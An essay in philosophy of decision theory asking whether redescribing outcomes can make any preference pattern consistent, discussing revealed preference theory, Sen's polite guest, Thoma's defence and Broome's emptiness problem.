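# Do an agent's preferences have a determinate content that redescription cannot change?

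## Preferences, options and three ways of redescribing them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together. It mostly leaves open what people should want, but it has rules about which preferences they can combine. The best-known rule, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Economists use such rules to model consumers and investors, and many philosophers consider following them a large part of being rational. But the rules apply to options under some description, and preferences that break a rule under one description can satisfy it under another.

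In *The precision fallacy*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2026) describes a renter who compares three flats, two at a time.

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flat | small | medium | close |
| Middle flat | medium | short | far |
| Large flat | large | long | medium |

The renter prefers the large flat to the middle one because it has more room and is closer to nature. They prefer the middle flat to the small one because it has more room and a shorter commute, and the small flat to the large one because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. In each pair, the preferred flat is better on two of the three points, but together the preferences form a cycle, which transitivity forbids.

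Suppose the renter objects to this verdict and says that the small flat is two options. Taking it when the large flat was on offer is a modest way to live, which the renter likes. Taking it over the middle flat, which is only a little bigger, has no such appeal. On this count there are four options, and they form an ordinary ranking from best to worst: the small flat after refusing the large one, the large flat, the middle flat, and the small flat after refusing the middle one.

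Whether this is a good reply depends on what the preferences were originally about, and so on what fixes a preference's content. That might be the renter's choices, the thoughts behind them, or whatever interpretation makes the best sense of the renter as a whole. It also depends on whether a redescription can be false. A renter who never cared about modesty, and who thought of it only when someone pointed out the circle, seems to be saying something untrue in citing it, but it is not obvious what makes it untrue if the choices are the same either way. The reply also raises a problem of evidence, because the new ranking places the small flat after refusing the large one above the small flat after refusing the middle one, and no letting agent could offer a choice between those two. Can a rule such as transitivity bind preferences that are so hard to reveal?

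### The basic terms

An agent weakly prefers one option to another when the agent ranks it at least as high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines strict preference and indifference in terms of weak preference. An agent strictly prefers x to y when the agent ranks x at least as high as y but does not rank y at least as high as x. The agent is indifferent between them when the agent ranks each at least as high as the other. Transitivity is officially a condition on weak preference, and a circle of strict preferences like the renter's always violates it. Completeness requires the agent to have some ranking, even if only indifference, between any two options.

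A menu is the set of options available on one occasion of choice. The renter faced three menus of two flats each. An outcome is what results from a choice, and theorists differ over how much detail its description should include. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory set the standard format, wanted outcomes to cover everything that might happen to the person. James Joyce, a later decision theorist, proposed a test, which Thoma sets out in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*. A description of an outcome is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. By this test, the renter's complaint is justified if having refused the large flat does make the small one more attractive to this renter, because "the small flat" is then an incomplete description.

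Most real options have uncertain outcomes. Under the standard theory, an agent facing such options should maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing an option with the highest total. Thoma's example is a choice between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. The boat has an even chance of being seaworthy. Suppose life on a seaworthy boat has a utility of 200, life on a storm-damaged boat 20, and life at home 100 whatever the state of the boat. The expected utility of the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, and that of home is 100, so the agent should choose the boat.

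Many decision theorists take numbers like 200 and 20 to be only a convenient summary of an agent's preferences. They justify this with a representation theorem, which proves that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, then numbers can be assigned to the options that rank them just as the agent does. In the simplest case, with a finite set of options and no uncertainty, such numbers exist exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The renter's preferences are not transitive, so no numbers can represent them. The large flat's number would have to be higher than the middle flat's, the middle flat's higher than the small flat's, and the small flat's higher than the large flat's.

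John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger theorem in 1944. It adds preferences between gambles and further axioms about them. An agent who satisfies the axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of numbers assigned to the outcomes. In the boat example, the three utilities mean that the agent would be indifferent between home and the boat if the chance of a seaworthy boat were four in nine, since 4/9 × 200 + 5/9 × 20 = 100. Utilities of 1 for the sound boat, 0 for the damaged one and 4/9 for home represent the same preferences and lead to the same choices.

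These theorems take the list of outcomes as given. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory always does this, assuming that a description already contains everything the agent cares about and providing no way to check whether it does. Joyce's test is a rule about descriptions, but it is not a counterexample, because one can apply it only after settling whether the agent prefers the outcome with the added circumstance to the outcome without it, which is what is in dispute in the renter's case.

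### Finer individuation, rewording and reattribution

Philosophers use "redescription" for at least three different operations.

Finer individuation splits one outcome into several. The renter's reply does this, but there are more ordinary cases. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) describes a flatmate who watches Thoma drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both drinks available on both days. If the only outcomes are "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", and Thoma is not indifferent between them, her preferences contradict each other. But on the second morning Thoma had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. The contradiction disappears once the flatmate distinguishes coffee before an important meeting from coffee on an ordinary day, and this redescription is uncontroversially legitimate.

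Rewording describes the same outcome in different words. For example, a landlord can advertise a flat's rent as 1,000 a month or 12,000 a year. A tenant who would sign at the first figure but refuse at the second is responding differently to the same offer.

Reattribution leaves the choices or preferences as they are and explains them by different beliefs, desires or decision rules. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, explain Franz's walk from his office to Starbucks by his desire for coffee and his belief that Starbucks had some and the office had none. The walk is also consistent with Franz wanting a break from his desk and having no view about the coffee in the office. The numbers in expected utility theory can vary in a similar way. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, lists several combinations of degrees of belief,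 utilities and decision rules that all generate the same set of preferences.

Of the three operations, only finer individuation changes which outcomes transitivity applies to, so only it can remove a circle of preferences by adding outcomes. Rewording adds none, so if a preference flips with the wording, either the agent ranks one outcome in two incompatible ways or the two phrases meant different things to the agent. In the second case, the defence becomes one of finer individuation and needs a difference that the agent cares about. Mamou makes the related point that a critic who calls the agent inconsistent assumes that the two wordings describe the same problem, and ought to defend that assumption.

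Finer individuation and reattribution are, if anything, easier to confuse, because both can start from the same record of choices. The renter's three choices fit the story about modesty, but they also fit a rule of thumb, which is to count the points on which each flat is better and take the winner. If the modesty story is right, the renter has a consistent ranking of four outcomes and has done nothing wrong. If the renter was following the rule, there were only ever three outcomes, and the rule led the renter to make circular choices. So a proof that several explanations fit the same choices shows only that the choices alone do not settle whether the agent obeyed transitivity.

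The word "redescription" can also prejudge the matter, because it suggests that someone is tampering with an original description. Wolfgang Schwarz objects that a list of material goods is not the correct description of an outcome by default, so people who mention anything else should not automatically count as redescribing it. That seems right, and the coffee case supports it. "Drinks coffee" was a poor description, although it does not follow that every finer description is a good one.

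### Three views of what a preference is

Revealed preference theory holds that preferences are patterns in actual or possible choices. To prefer coffee to tea is to choose coffee when both are on offer, or to be someone who would choose it if they were. Dietrich and List distinguish this claim about what preferences are from the weaker claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use. Someone could accept the weaker claim and still believe that preferences are states of mind.

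Mentalism holds that preferences are real mental states that help to cause choices. Dietrich and List defend it by comparing preferences with electrons, which physicists can't observe directly but accept because their best theories require them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists hold a view of this kind, in which a preference is a judgement about which option is better or more desirable, and explains the choice.

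Interpretivism holds that an agent's attitudes are those that the best overall interpretation of the agent assigns. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds the view in the work of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson and states it using an imaginary Ideal Interpreter, who starts with no knowledge of the subject's attitudes and whose verdict about them necessarily matches the truth. The interpreter may take inner facts into account, such as the discovery that the subject is a hollow shell controlled from Mars, so interpretivism need not be a theory about behaviour alone.

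Which of these views we adopt affects how demanding the rules are. If preference is just choice, completeness is almost always satisfied, since a person faced with a menu has to end up with something. But a person may well have no judgement about two very different options, so completeness is a substantial demand if preference is a judgement.

For a mentalist, whether the story about modesty is true depends on whether a liking for modest living was part of what moved the renter, even if nobody can find out. An interpretivist would ask whether the story fits the rest of the renter's life, including the car, the holidays and what the renter says about other people's houses. A revealed preference theorist has only the renter's choices as evidence. The long-running dispute over whether choices are enough is largely about cases where two such stories fit every recorded choice.

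There may also be no fact about what an agent prefers. Dennett and Davidson, as Byrne notes, both allow that it is sometimes indeterminate what a person believes or desires. Thoma argues in *The precision fallacy* that ordinary people's desires are often vague, and that it is often unsettled how they should weigh one desire against another. Expected utility theory may require such a person to adopt a precise ranking even when there is no particular ranking they ought to adopt. A renter who has never decided how many minutes of commuting an extra room is worth might be in this position.

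### Moderate and extreme Humeans

Much of the interest in these questions comes from a view of practical reason that descends from David Hume. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Hume wrote that it is not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two ways of following him. An extreme Humean holds that neither single preferences nor combinations of them can be irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but holds that some combinations are irrational.

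The moderate Humean recognises two sorts of constraint on preferences. One connects means with ends. If you prefer the result of action A to the result of action B, and do not care about the actions in themselves, it is irrational to prefer B to A. The other is consistency, and transitivity is the standard example.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes decision theory, when it serves as a theory of how people ought to choose, as a formal version of the moderate position. On this view, practical rationality consists only of the consistency conditions. A theory that also condemned certain desires outright would have other grounds for criticism, even if its consistency conditions ruled out nothing. The moderate Humean has no other grounds, at least where means and ends are not at issue. If transitivity rules out no pattern of preference,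 the moderate position loses the main thing that separates it from the extreme one. Unrestricted finer individuation threatens this result, which is known as the emptiness problem.

A moderate Humean cannot reply that it is silly for the renter to care about having refused a larger flat, because that would condemn a preference taken by itself. The moderate Humean can only argue that the renter does not have this preference, or that the renter's preferences still conflict when correctly described. Either argument requires an account of what makes a description of a preference correct.

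## Romeo and the polite guest: what a record of choices leaves out

On the simplest account, a description of an agent's preference is correct as long as it fits the agent's choices. A revealed preference theorist can therefore check a description of the renter's preference against what the renter picks, without knowing what the renter is thinking. Many economists have accepted something like this since the middle of the twentieth century, but most philosophers of economics reject it. Two cases show why. In one, a man chooses while badly mistaken about his options. In the other, a guest's choices look erratic until one knows what the guest is trying to do.

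### Reading preferences off choices

Paul Samuelson began the programme in 1938. At the time, economists explained demand with preferences and utilities that nobody knew how to measure, and Samuelson wanted to derive the same conclusions from conditions on choices alone. The condition he proposed became known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B is also affordable, the axiom rules out the same shopper buying B on another day when A is affordable. Buying B when A is too expensive is consistent with the axiom, because that purchase is no evidence about how the shopper compares the two.

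The weak axiom did not yield everything the older theory implied about demand. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom, which also forbids longer cycles of purchases, and showed that it has the same implications for demand as the older theory. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use these tools largely for prediction, fitting a utility function to a person's observed choices to work out what that person would choose from other menus.

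In *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, Schenone (2024) says that an agent strictly reveals a preference for x over y by choosing only x from a menu of x and y. By a standard theorem, an agent satisfies the weak axiom exactly when some complete and transitive ranking has the agent's choice at the top of every menu, and that ranking is the one that the pairwise choices reveal. Schenone points out that the axiom ensures both that the pairwise choices form a ranking and that this ranking fits the choices from larger menus. One can hold without the other. Schenone imagines a shopper who takes apples over bananas, kiwis or dates, and takes bananas or kiwis over dates. These choices form a ranking with dates at the bottom. But when all four fruits are available, the shopper is willing to take either apples or dates, which does not fit the ranking.

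An economist can use all of these tools and still think that preferences are states of mind. Dietrich and List find a more radical view in Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2008 case for a "mindless economics". On this view, an economic theory has no content beyond its implications for choice, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory. If this is right, a redescription that fits every choice cannot be false.

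### Romeo's mistake

Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), uses Romeo to test the idea that choosing one available option over another is the same as preferring it. Romeo finds Juliet in her tomb, apparently dead, and drinks poison. She is only drugged and will soon wake up, so his available options include waiting and then living with her, but he chooses death. If the idea is right, Romeo prefers death to life with Juliet.

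This is plainly wrong, since Romeo kills himself because he thinks he has lost her. He presumably prefers life with Juliet to death, and death to life without her, but he believes that life with her is no longer possible. Hausman concludes that preferences influence choices only through beliefs, so an observer who does not know what Romeo believes cannot work out what he prefers. A different Romeo, who knew that Juliet was alive but would rather die than live with her, could drink the same poison at the same moment. If the message about the drug had reached the tomb in time, only the Romeo who wanted Juliet would have put the poison away.

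Given what Romeo believes, his choice is still good evidence that he prefers death to life without Juliet. So the case is compatible with the idea that people choose what they prefer, and even that choices are the best evidence of preferences. But the evidence has to include the options as Romeo understood them.

A revealed preference theorist might try to avoid this by appealing to hypothetical choices and saying that Romeo prefers life with Juliet because he would choose it if he could. But he could have chosen it, and he didn't. The account gives the right answer only if it concerns what Romeo would choose if he *believed* he could live with Juliet, which puts belief back into the definition. Hausman has argued more recently that a disposition to choose something, conditional on a hypothetical belief, is itself a mental preference. Someone who has never had to choose between toast with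 marmalade and bran flakes may well prefer the toast, and saying that they would choose it is a prediction based on how they are now.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, had already recommended giving up the notion of revealed preference altogether. He calls it unclear and argues that its defenders mistook the legitimate concern that economics should be testable for a demand that economists never refer to subjective states. His main illustration is game theory. If one player moves first and another responds, the first player's move depends on their preferences among outcomes that only the second player can choose between. Similarly, a voter chooses a ballot paper, but a preference about who wins explains the vote.

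Economists could easily have overlooked the problem because models of consumer choice, where the theory started, usually assume that shoppers know everything relevant about the goods on offer. If shoppers' beliefs are always correct, the theorist can leave those beliefs out, and purchases alone seem to reveal what shoppers prefer.

### The second-largest piece of cake

The guest in Sen (1993), *Internal Consistency of Choice*, knows everything, unlike Romeo, who goes wrong through ignorance. Restricting the theory to people who know their options might therefore deal with Romeo, but not with the guest. As Baccelli and Mongin (2021) describe the example in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, the guest chooses first from three pieces of cake, x, y and z, in rising order of size, and takes y. From another plate with only x and y, the guest takes x. Sen explains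 that the guest is being polite and always leaves the largest piece for someone else.

These choices violate the contraction property, which requires that an agent who chooses an option from a menu would still choose it if some of the other options were removed. Let C(A) be the set of options that the agent is willing to choose from menu A. If B is a smaller menu contained in A, and an option *a* is in both B and C(A), then *a* must also be in C(B). The guest chooses y from A = {x, y, z} but x from B = {x, y}, even though y is still available.

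The property is more basic than transitivity. If the guest were following any ranking of the three pieces, even one with gaps or cycles, the guest would have to rank y at least as high as x to choose y from the full plate. The guest would then also be willing to choose y when only x and y are left. The guest is not willing to, so the guest is following no ranking of the pieces. Baccelli and Mongin note that the question of transitivity arises only when there is a ranking.

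A guest who always takes the second-largest piece will take the smaller of any two pieces. Under the pairwise definition, the guest therefore strictly prefers x to y, y to z and x to z, where x is the smallest piece and z the largest. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it is false, at least for a guest who takes the bigger piece when eating alone. An economist who saw only choices between two pieces would conclude that the guest prefers small portions, and would find no inconsistency in the choices until someone put out a third piece.

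Sen concludes more generally that the idea of internal consistency of choice is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Whether the guest's two choices are correct depends on the guest's aim. A guest who wants as much cake as good manners allow chooses correctly both times, one who wants as much cake as possible fails both times, and one on a diet who wants the smallest piece fails only when choosing from the full plate. The choices violate the contraction property in the same way in all three cases. Someone who always takes the largest piece satisfies the property, but if they meant to be polite, they fail every time.

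In a companion essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen answers yes, although he accepts that economists will still have practical reasons to use conditions of internal consistency. He also tries to show that theorists can manage without them. The main formal result of the 1993 paper extends Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a social choice can meet a short list of plausible demands. Sen's version does not require social choices to be internally consistent.

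A defender of the contraction property can answer that Sen has described the options badly. Baccelli and Mongin discuss two alternatives. One includes what the guest leaves for the other person, so that taking x and leaving y is a different option from taking x and leaving y or z. No option is then on both menus, so the guest's choices cannot violate the property. Baccelli and Mongin regard this kind of defence as trivial, and if theorists may split options whenever they like, it is available for any choices. The other description labels the pieces by rank. The small plate then holds a largest and a second-largest piece, the full plate holds those and a smallest piece, and the guest takes the second-largest from both. These choices satisfy the property but could have violated it, so this defence seems less trivial. But it supports Sen's conclusion more than it undermines it, because the reason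 for using rank is that Sen has mentioned the guest's manners, and the two choices alone don't show that rank is the right label and weight the wrong one.

In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) instead build the norm into the test of whether a ranking explains the choices. The theorist removes the options the norm forbids, then checks whether the agent picks the best of the rest. If the norm forbids taking the largest piece, the guest can choose x or y from the full plate and takes y, the larger. From the two-piece plate, the guest can take only x. On this account, the guest could prefer larger pieces to smaller ones while obeying a rule about which to take. This ranking is the reverse of the one the pairwise definition gave for the same guest's choices between two pieces.

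### When the menu is news

Sen's other example resembles the cake case but has a different explanation. Someone invited to an acquaintance's home for tea chooses going (x) over not going (y). When the acquaintance then offers cocaine (z) as an alternative to the tea, the person stays away. This also violates the contraction property, since the person chooses y from the menu of three but not from the menu of two. The person's choice changed because they learned something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine.

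Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa used a similar example in the 1950s. In Schenone's version, a diner prefers chicken to steak tartare, but switches to the tartare after learning that the restaurant also serves frog legs, because frog legs are a sign of a good restaurant.

Both cases are closer to Romeo than to the polite guest, because a belief changes between the menus. If a neighbour had mentioned the cocaine beforehand, the invited person would have turned down the tea even when it was the only thing on offer. Nothing the polite guest could learn beforehand would have a comparable effect, since taking y is polite only when z is on the plate. So a theorist who adds beliefs to the record of choices can explain the refusal of tea fairly easily. To explain the guest's choice, the theorist must also know that the guest responds to a piece's place among the others.

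### Thoma's reply

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), the fullest recent defence of the behavioural view, accepts much of this. Thoma holds that the argument from belief establishes only that revealed preference theorists must accept a limited mentalism about options. They must take account of the agent's mind when they describe what the agent is choosing between, but they can then still treat the preference itself as a pattern in choices.

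She sets two requirements for a description. It should be consistent with the agent's beliefs about the available actions and their consequences, as long as those beliefs do not contradict each other. It should also include any feature the agent perceives in the situation if the agent would, in some cases, choose differently depending on whether they believed the feature was there.

These requirements handle all the examples so far. Romeo was choosing between death and life without Juliet, and he preferred death. The invited person was choosing between staying at home and having tea with someone who keeps cocaine in the house. Whether a piece is the largest on the plate affects what the polite guest takes, so it belongs in the description.

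Thoma stops at beliefs because motives are so varied. People choose out of habit, impulse or obligation, and sometimes after long calculation, and researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A theory that leaves the causes of choice unspecified can cover all of these cases, provided that the choosers respond consistently to what they believe or register about their surroundings. She also doubts that people ordinarily have mental states as specific as mentalism requires. For preferences to satisfy the axioms, their objects must be very detailed, such as drinking coffee in the morning when one is not running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. People like coffee, and on some mornings they also want to stay calm. These ordinary desires explain what they drink, and the detailed preference is a convenient summary of the resulting choices.

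If that is right, a theory can describe an outcome more finely than the agent thinks of it. The description "the second-largest of three" belongs in the theory if the guest's choices change with a piece's rank when the guest notices that rank, even if the guest never thinks of the piece under that description.

### What Beck and Hausman say against it

The philosopher Lukas Beck asks why some perceived features should go into the description and others should not. The guest can see the colour of the plate as well as the sizes of the pieces, but Thoma would leave out the colour because it makes no difference to the guest's choices. Beck thinks the natural explanation for this is that the guest's motives respond to size and rank but not to colour. If he is right, an economist who applies Thoma's test is gathering information about motives and calling it something else, and Thoma's proposal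 differs only in wording from older ones, which describe options by the features the agent's preferences track.

This objection seems to prove less than Beck wants. An experimenter could vary what guests believe about the plate, watch what they take, and discover that rank matters and colour does not. The experimenter would know that something in the guest responds to rank, without knowing whether it was consideration for others, fear of the host or a habit from childhood. A doctor can likewise establish that a patient reacts to penicillin without knowing how the reaction works. Still, Beck is right that the test works only if something about the agent, besides the choices already made, settles what the agent would do.

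Beck also varies Thoma's example of coffee and tea. Suppose an observer sees the agent only on days when she has no important meeting. She drinks coffee every time, so a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits the whole record. The function summarizes her actual choices correctly but misdescribes what produces them, because she would switch to tea before an important meeting. Beck takes this to show that attributing a preference to someone should restrict what their decision mechanism could be like, and that such restrictions are what make preferences explanatory.

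The example is a strong objection to identifying preferences with actual choices. It is a weaker objection to Thoma, who also counts hypothetical choices and so agrees that the observer has got the preference wrong.

Beck has a better answer on the question of detailed contents. A functionalist holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and economic theory can specify that role just as well as everyday talk about desires can. The whole mechanism that leads Thoma to coffee on most days and tea before meetings could then count as her preference, even though she is never conscious of all of it. A functionalist can say this without describing how the mechanism works, since many different mechanisms could play the same role. Thoma anticipates this reply and objects that we gain nothing by calling the whole process a preference. Beck concedes that such a preference would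 be a shallow explanation of one cup of coffee, but argues that a preference ranking that accounts for a large set of choices rules out many mechanisms that could have produced only some of them.

Hausman rejects Thoma's contrast. He takes preferences to be total comparative evaluations, rankings that reflect everything the agent finds relevant apart from beliefs and constraints. He agrees that people do not have such rankings over completely specified situations, but points out that their choices are no more finely specified. Thoma only drank coffee on one morning and tea on the other. Even an observer who had watched her for months would be surprised on the day she had tea for a sore throat. Mentalists and behaviourists both use fairly coarse descriptions and assume, as an idealisation, that the circumstances they omit make no difference.

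Hausman's other complaint is about what remains observable. In an example he takes from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. On Thoma's account, they made different choices from different menus, and nobody could have discovered this by watching them eat. Yet much of the appeal of revealed preference theory was that anyone can observe choices. Moreover, working out Tony's beliefs from his behavior usually requires assumptions about what he wants. Hausman allows that Thoma can reply to this last point that economists do not need a theory of how to attribute beliefs. They could just ask Tony whether he thought Vesuvio was open, but they would then be accepting what he says as evidence about his mind.

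### States of mind, dispositions and patterns

The comparison with electrons that Dietrich and List use to defend mentalism rests on the principle that researchers in any normal science should provisionally treat as real whatever their best theories are committed to, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. A theory is committed to whatever is present in every admissible interpretation that makes it true, much as arithmetic is committed to something with the structure of the natural numbers. Economics is a normal science, and its best theories of decisions are committed to relations that play the role of preferences and beliefs.

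The argument is valid, but it may establish little about content. Thoma can agree that every decision model contains a preference relation and still deny that the relation stands for anything beyond what the agent would choose. Dietrich and List answer that motivating action is at least a sign of a mental state. Even if they are right, the argument leaves open whether that state has the detailed content the theory assigns to it or something much vaguer.

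Dietrich and List are more persuasive about the polite guest, who takes the medium-sized apple when there is a large one, and the small apple when the large one is gone. No ranking of apples fits these choices, but it would be uncharitable to call the guest irrational. The guest might have preferences about combinations of apples and circumstances, might be following a norm of politeness, or might want the host's esteem. The recorded choices fit all three explanations, but Dietrich and List think there is still a fact about which is true. The explanations attribute different thoughts to the guest, so they predict different answers to a sincere question, and they may predict different behaviour in unobserved situations. For example, a guest who wants esteem might take the large apple once the host has left the room.

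They do not think every difference between two representations is real. Choices among gambles leave open whether one outcome has exactly twice the utility of another, and most economists think there is no fact about this. At the other extreme, when an agent's choices without risk are complete and well behaved, only one ranking fits them, and the dispute about what the ranking stands for has few practical consequences. The guest's case falls between these two. Some of the rival explanations predict different choices in other situations, so a behaviourist who counts hypothetical choices can accept that those explanations differ. The harder cases are explanations that differ only in what goes through the guest's mind.

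Guala, in *Preferences* (2019), denies that preferences must be either behaviour or mental states. On this view, preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and different things can underlie the same disposition. A wine glass and a biscuit are both fragile, for different physical reasons. In the same way, a person's preference may rest on their psychology and a committee's on its voting procedure. Guala thinks this explains why economists are reluctant to say what preferences are. Hausman finds the point compelling and now accepts that his own account covers only human preferences, since committees, other animals and robots can have such dispositions too.

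Guala's view can also handle agents who behave alike for different reasons. In another of his examples, two neighbours refuse to contribute to a Christmas fair. One expects that nobody else will contribute, and is sorry that there will be no fair. The other hates Christmas fairs. Only the first would contribute if others did, and this difference in disposition can be stated without describing anyone's inner life. Beck comments that an observer who hears about the regret can guess at the difference before anyone's behaviour has changed. This is easy to explain if regret and choice have a common source in the person's mind, but a strict behaviourist has no comparably simple explanation of why the regret is relevant.

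A remaining worry is that preferences cannot explain choices if they are nothing but choices. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, splits this worry into two objections. The first is that saying someone chose x because they preferred x appears to explain the choice in terms of itself. The second is that patterns in choices do not seem to cause choices. Vredenburgh replies that both objections rest on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. They should instead hold that a theory explains by unifying, which means bringing many different facts under a few general patterns. A single ranking that covers everything a shopper buys, at many different prices, does this whether or not the ranking is a cause.

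This may well save economists' explanations of a shopper's purchases. It helps less with the polite guest, because a liking for second-largest pieces and a liking for large pieces under a rule of politeness unify the same choices about equally well. And economists do sometimes treat preferences as causes. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers coffee to tea must also prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. If something turned the person against coffee, both choices should change. But if, to adapt an argument of Beck's, a stranger jogged the person's arm so that it landed on the tea, we would have no reason to expect a different choice about the coin toss. The two choices therefore seem to be connected by a common cause.

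### How much the concession gives away

Thoma's concession makes the content of a preference depend on the agent's mind in at least one important way. Compare a Romeo who thinks that Juliet is dead with one who knows that she is alive and wants to be rid of her. Both act the same way in the same tomb. Thoma's theorist must say that the first prefers death to life without Juliet and the second prefers death to life with her, and the only basis for saying so is what each believes. So two agents can match in everything an onlooker could see and still have preferences about different things. Guala objects that including beliefs in the circumstances of choice uses the psychological concepts that revealed preference theory was meant to eliminate. That is a fair criticism of anyone who still shares Samuelson's aim of avoiding unobservable states, but Thoma does not. She wants to keep motives out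 of the theory, and she can do so at least in the cases of Romeo and the tea.

The case of the polite guest is harder to settle. Two guests might take the same piece from every plate, whatever they believed about it, one out of consideration and the other out of habit. It seems natural to say that they have the same preference for different reasons, and Thoma's theory gives that result. Another guest might badly want the largest piece but hold back because of a rule. In everyday speech, this guest prefers the largest piece. A theory based on choices has to deny that, and so does Hausman, a mentalist, because the total evaluations he counts as preferences already include the rule. The disagreement is partly about which mental state the word "preference" should refer to, and more information about the guest's choices or thoughts would not resolve it.

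Thoma's account is useful for the case of the renter with the three flats because it allows the story about modesty to be false and suggests how to catch some of the cases where it is. The letting agent could offer all three flats at once. According to the renter's story, the small flat is the best option whenever the renter has turned down the large one to get it, so the renter should take the small flat. Counting the points on which each flat is better gives no winner, since each flat beats one of the others and loses to the other. If the renter knows that all three are available and takes the large flat, the story is false, at least as the renter told it, and we can tell without asking what the renter was thinking. Taking the small flat would give the story some support, but a renter who could not decide and picked at random might also take it.

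## Maurice's holiday: how finer descriptions make any choices transitive

The renter's claim that the small flat is really two options follows a pattern that John Broome set out in the early 1990s, in a story about a man named Maurice. Broome told the story in *Weighing Goods* (1991), a book that applies economists' methods to ethics, and used it again in *Can a Humean be moderate?*

Maurice compares three ways to spend a holiday, two at a time. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. Transitivity requires him to prefer home to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. He doesn't mind turning them down for Rome, because he thinks of that choice as cultured.

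Maurice strictly prefers home (H) to Rome (R), Rome to mountaineering (M), and mountaineering to home, which can be written H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H. Filipović finds it hard to call him irrational, since he has an intelligible reason for each preference. The cycle arises because cowardice is an issue only when the choice is between home and the mountains. Anyone who judges options by several considerations can have cyclic preferences if some of those considerations apply only in certain pairings.

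Maurice can defend himself by splitting "home" into two outcomes. Let H(R) be staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and H(M) staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. His preferences are then H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M), which is an ordinary ranking of four outcomes. Cowardice, previously a reason that applied in only one comparison, is now a fixed feature of H(M), whatever Maurice compares it with.

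### Why splitting works for any pattern of choice

This method also works without a motive like cowardice. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can give no reason for it. We can still divide A into A(B) and A(C) and write A(B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A(C). The emptiness problem is Broome's conclusion that transitivity rules out nothing if theorists may split outcomes whenever they like.

Three options form three pairs, and each pair allows two strict choices, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of choice. Six are transitive, one for each way of ranking the three options from best to worst. The other two, Maurice's cycle and its reverse, are the only patterns that transitivity rules out before we split any options.

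Suppose we label each option with the alternative it was up against. This gives six alternatives, H(R), R(H), R(M), M(R), H(M) and M(H), each of which occurs in only one of the offered pairs. For any of the eight patterns, we can therefore assign 1 to each alternative the agent chose and 0 to each one the agent refused, without giving any alternative two different numbers. In Maurice's case, H(R), R(M) and M(H) score 1 and the other three score 0. A ranking by number is always complete and transitive, and the chosen alternative has the higher number in every pair, so all eight patterns fit a transitive ranking.

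The cyclic patterns fit as many orderings as the others do. Six alternatives can be strictly ordered in 720 ways, and each of the eight patterns agrees with exactly 90 of them.

The same construction works for any number of options.

| Options | Pairs | Patterns of strict choice | Transitive before labelling | Transitive after labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 64 |
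| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 35 trillion |

With ten options, only about one pattern of choices in ten million is transitive before labelling, so transitivity is a very strong requirement. Labelling makes every pattern transitive, so the requirement no longer rules any out.

The proof also works for indifference, since we can assign a 1 to both options in a pair when the agent would take either. It works for larger menus too, if each option's label names the whole menu. The polite guest's "y from a plate of three" and "y from a plate of two" are then separate alternatives, and the guest's choices fit a ranking. If someone takes home over Rome on Monday and Rome over home on Tuesday, the labels must also include the day.

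The proof shows that a transitive ranking exists for any set of choices, but not that the agent has that ranking. Transitivity also still applies to the labelled alternatives, and requires Maurice, for instance, to prefer H(R) to H(M). But this is not what Broome calls a practical preference, one between alternatives that someone could offer the agent as a choice. *Rational preference* (Dreier 1996) bases a reply to Broome on preferences of this kind.

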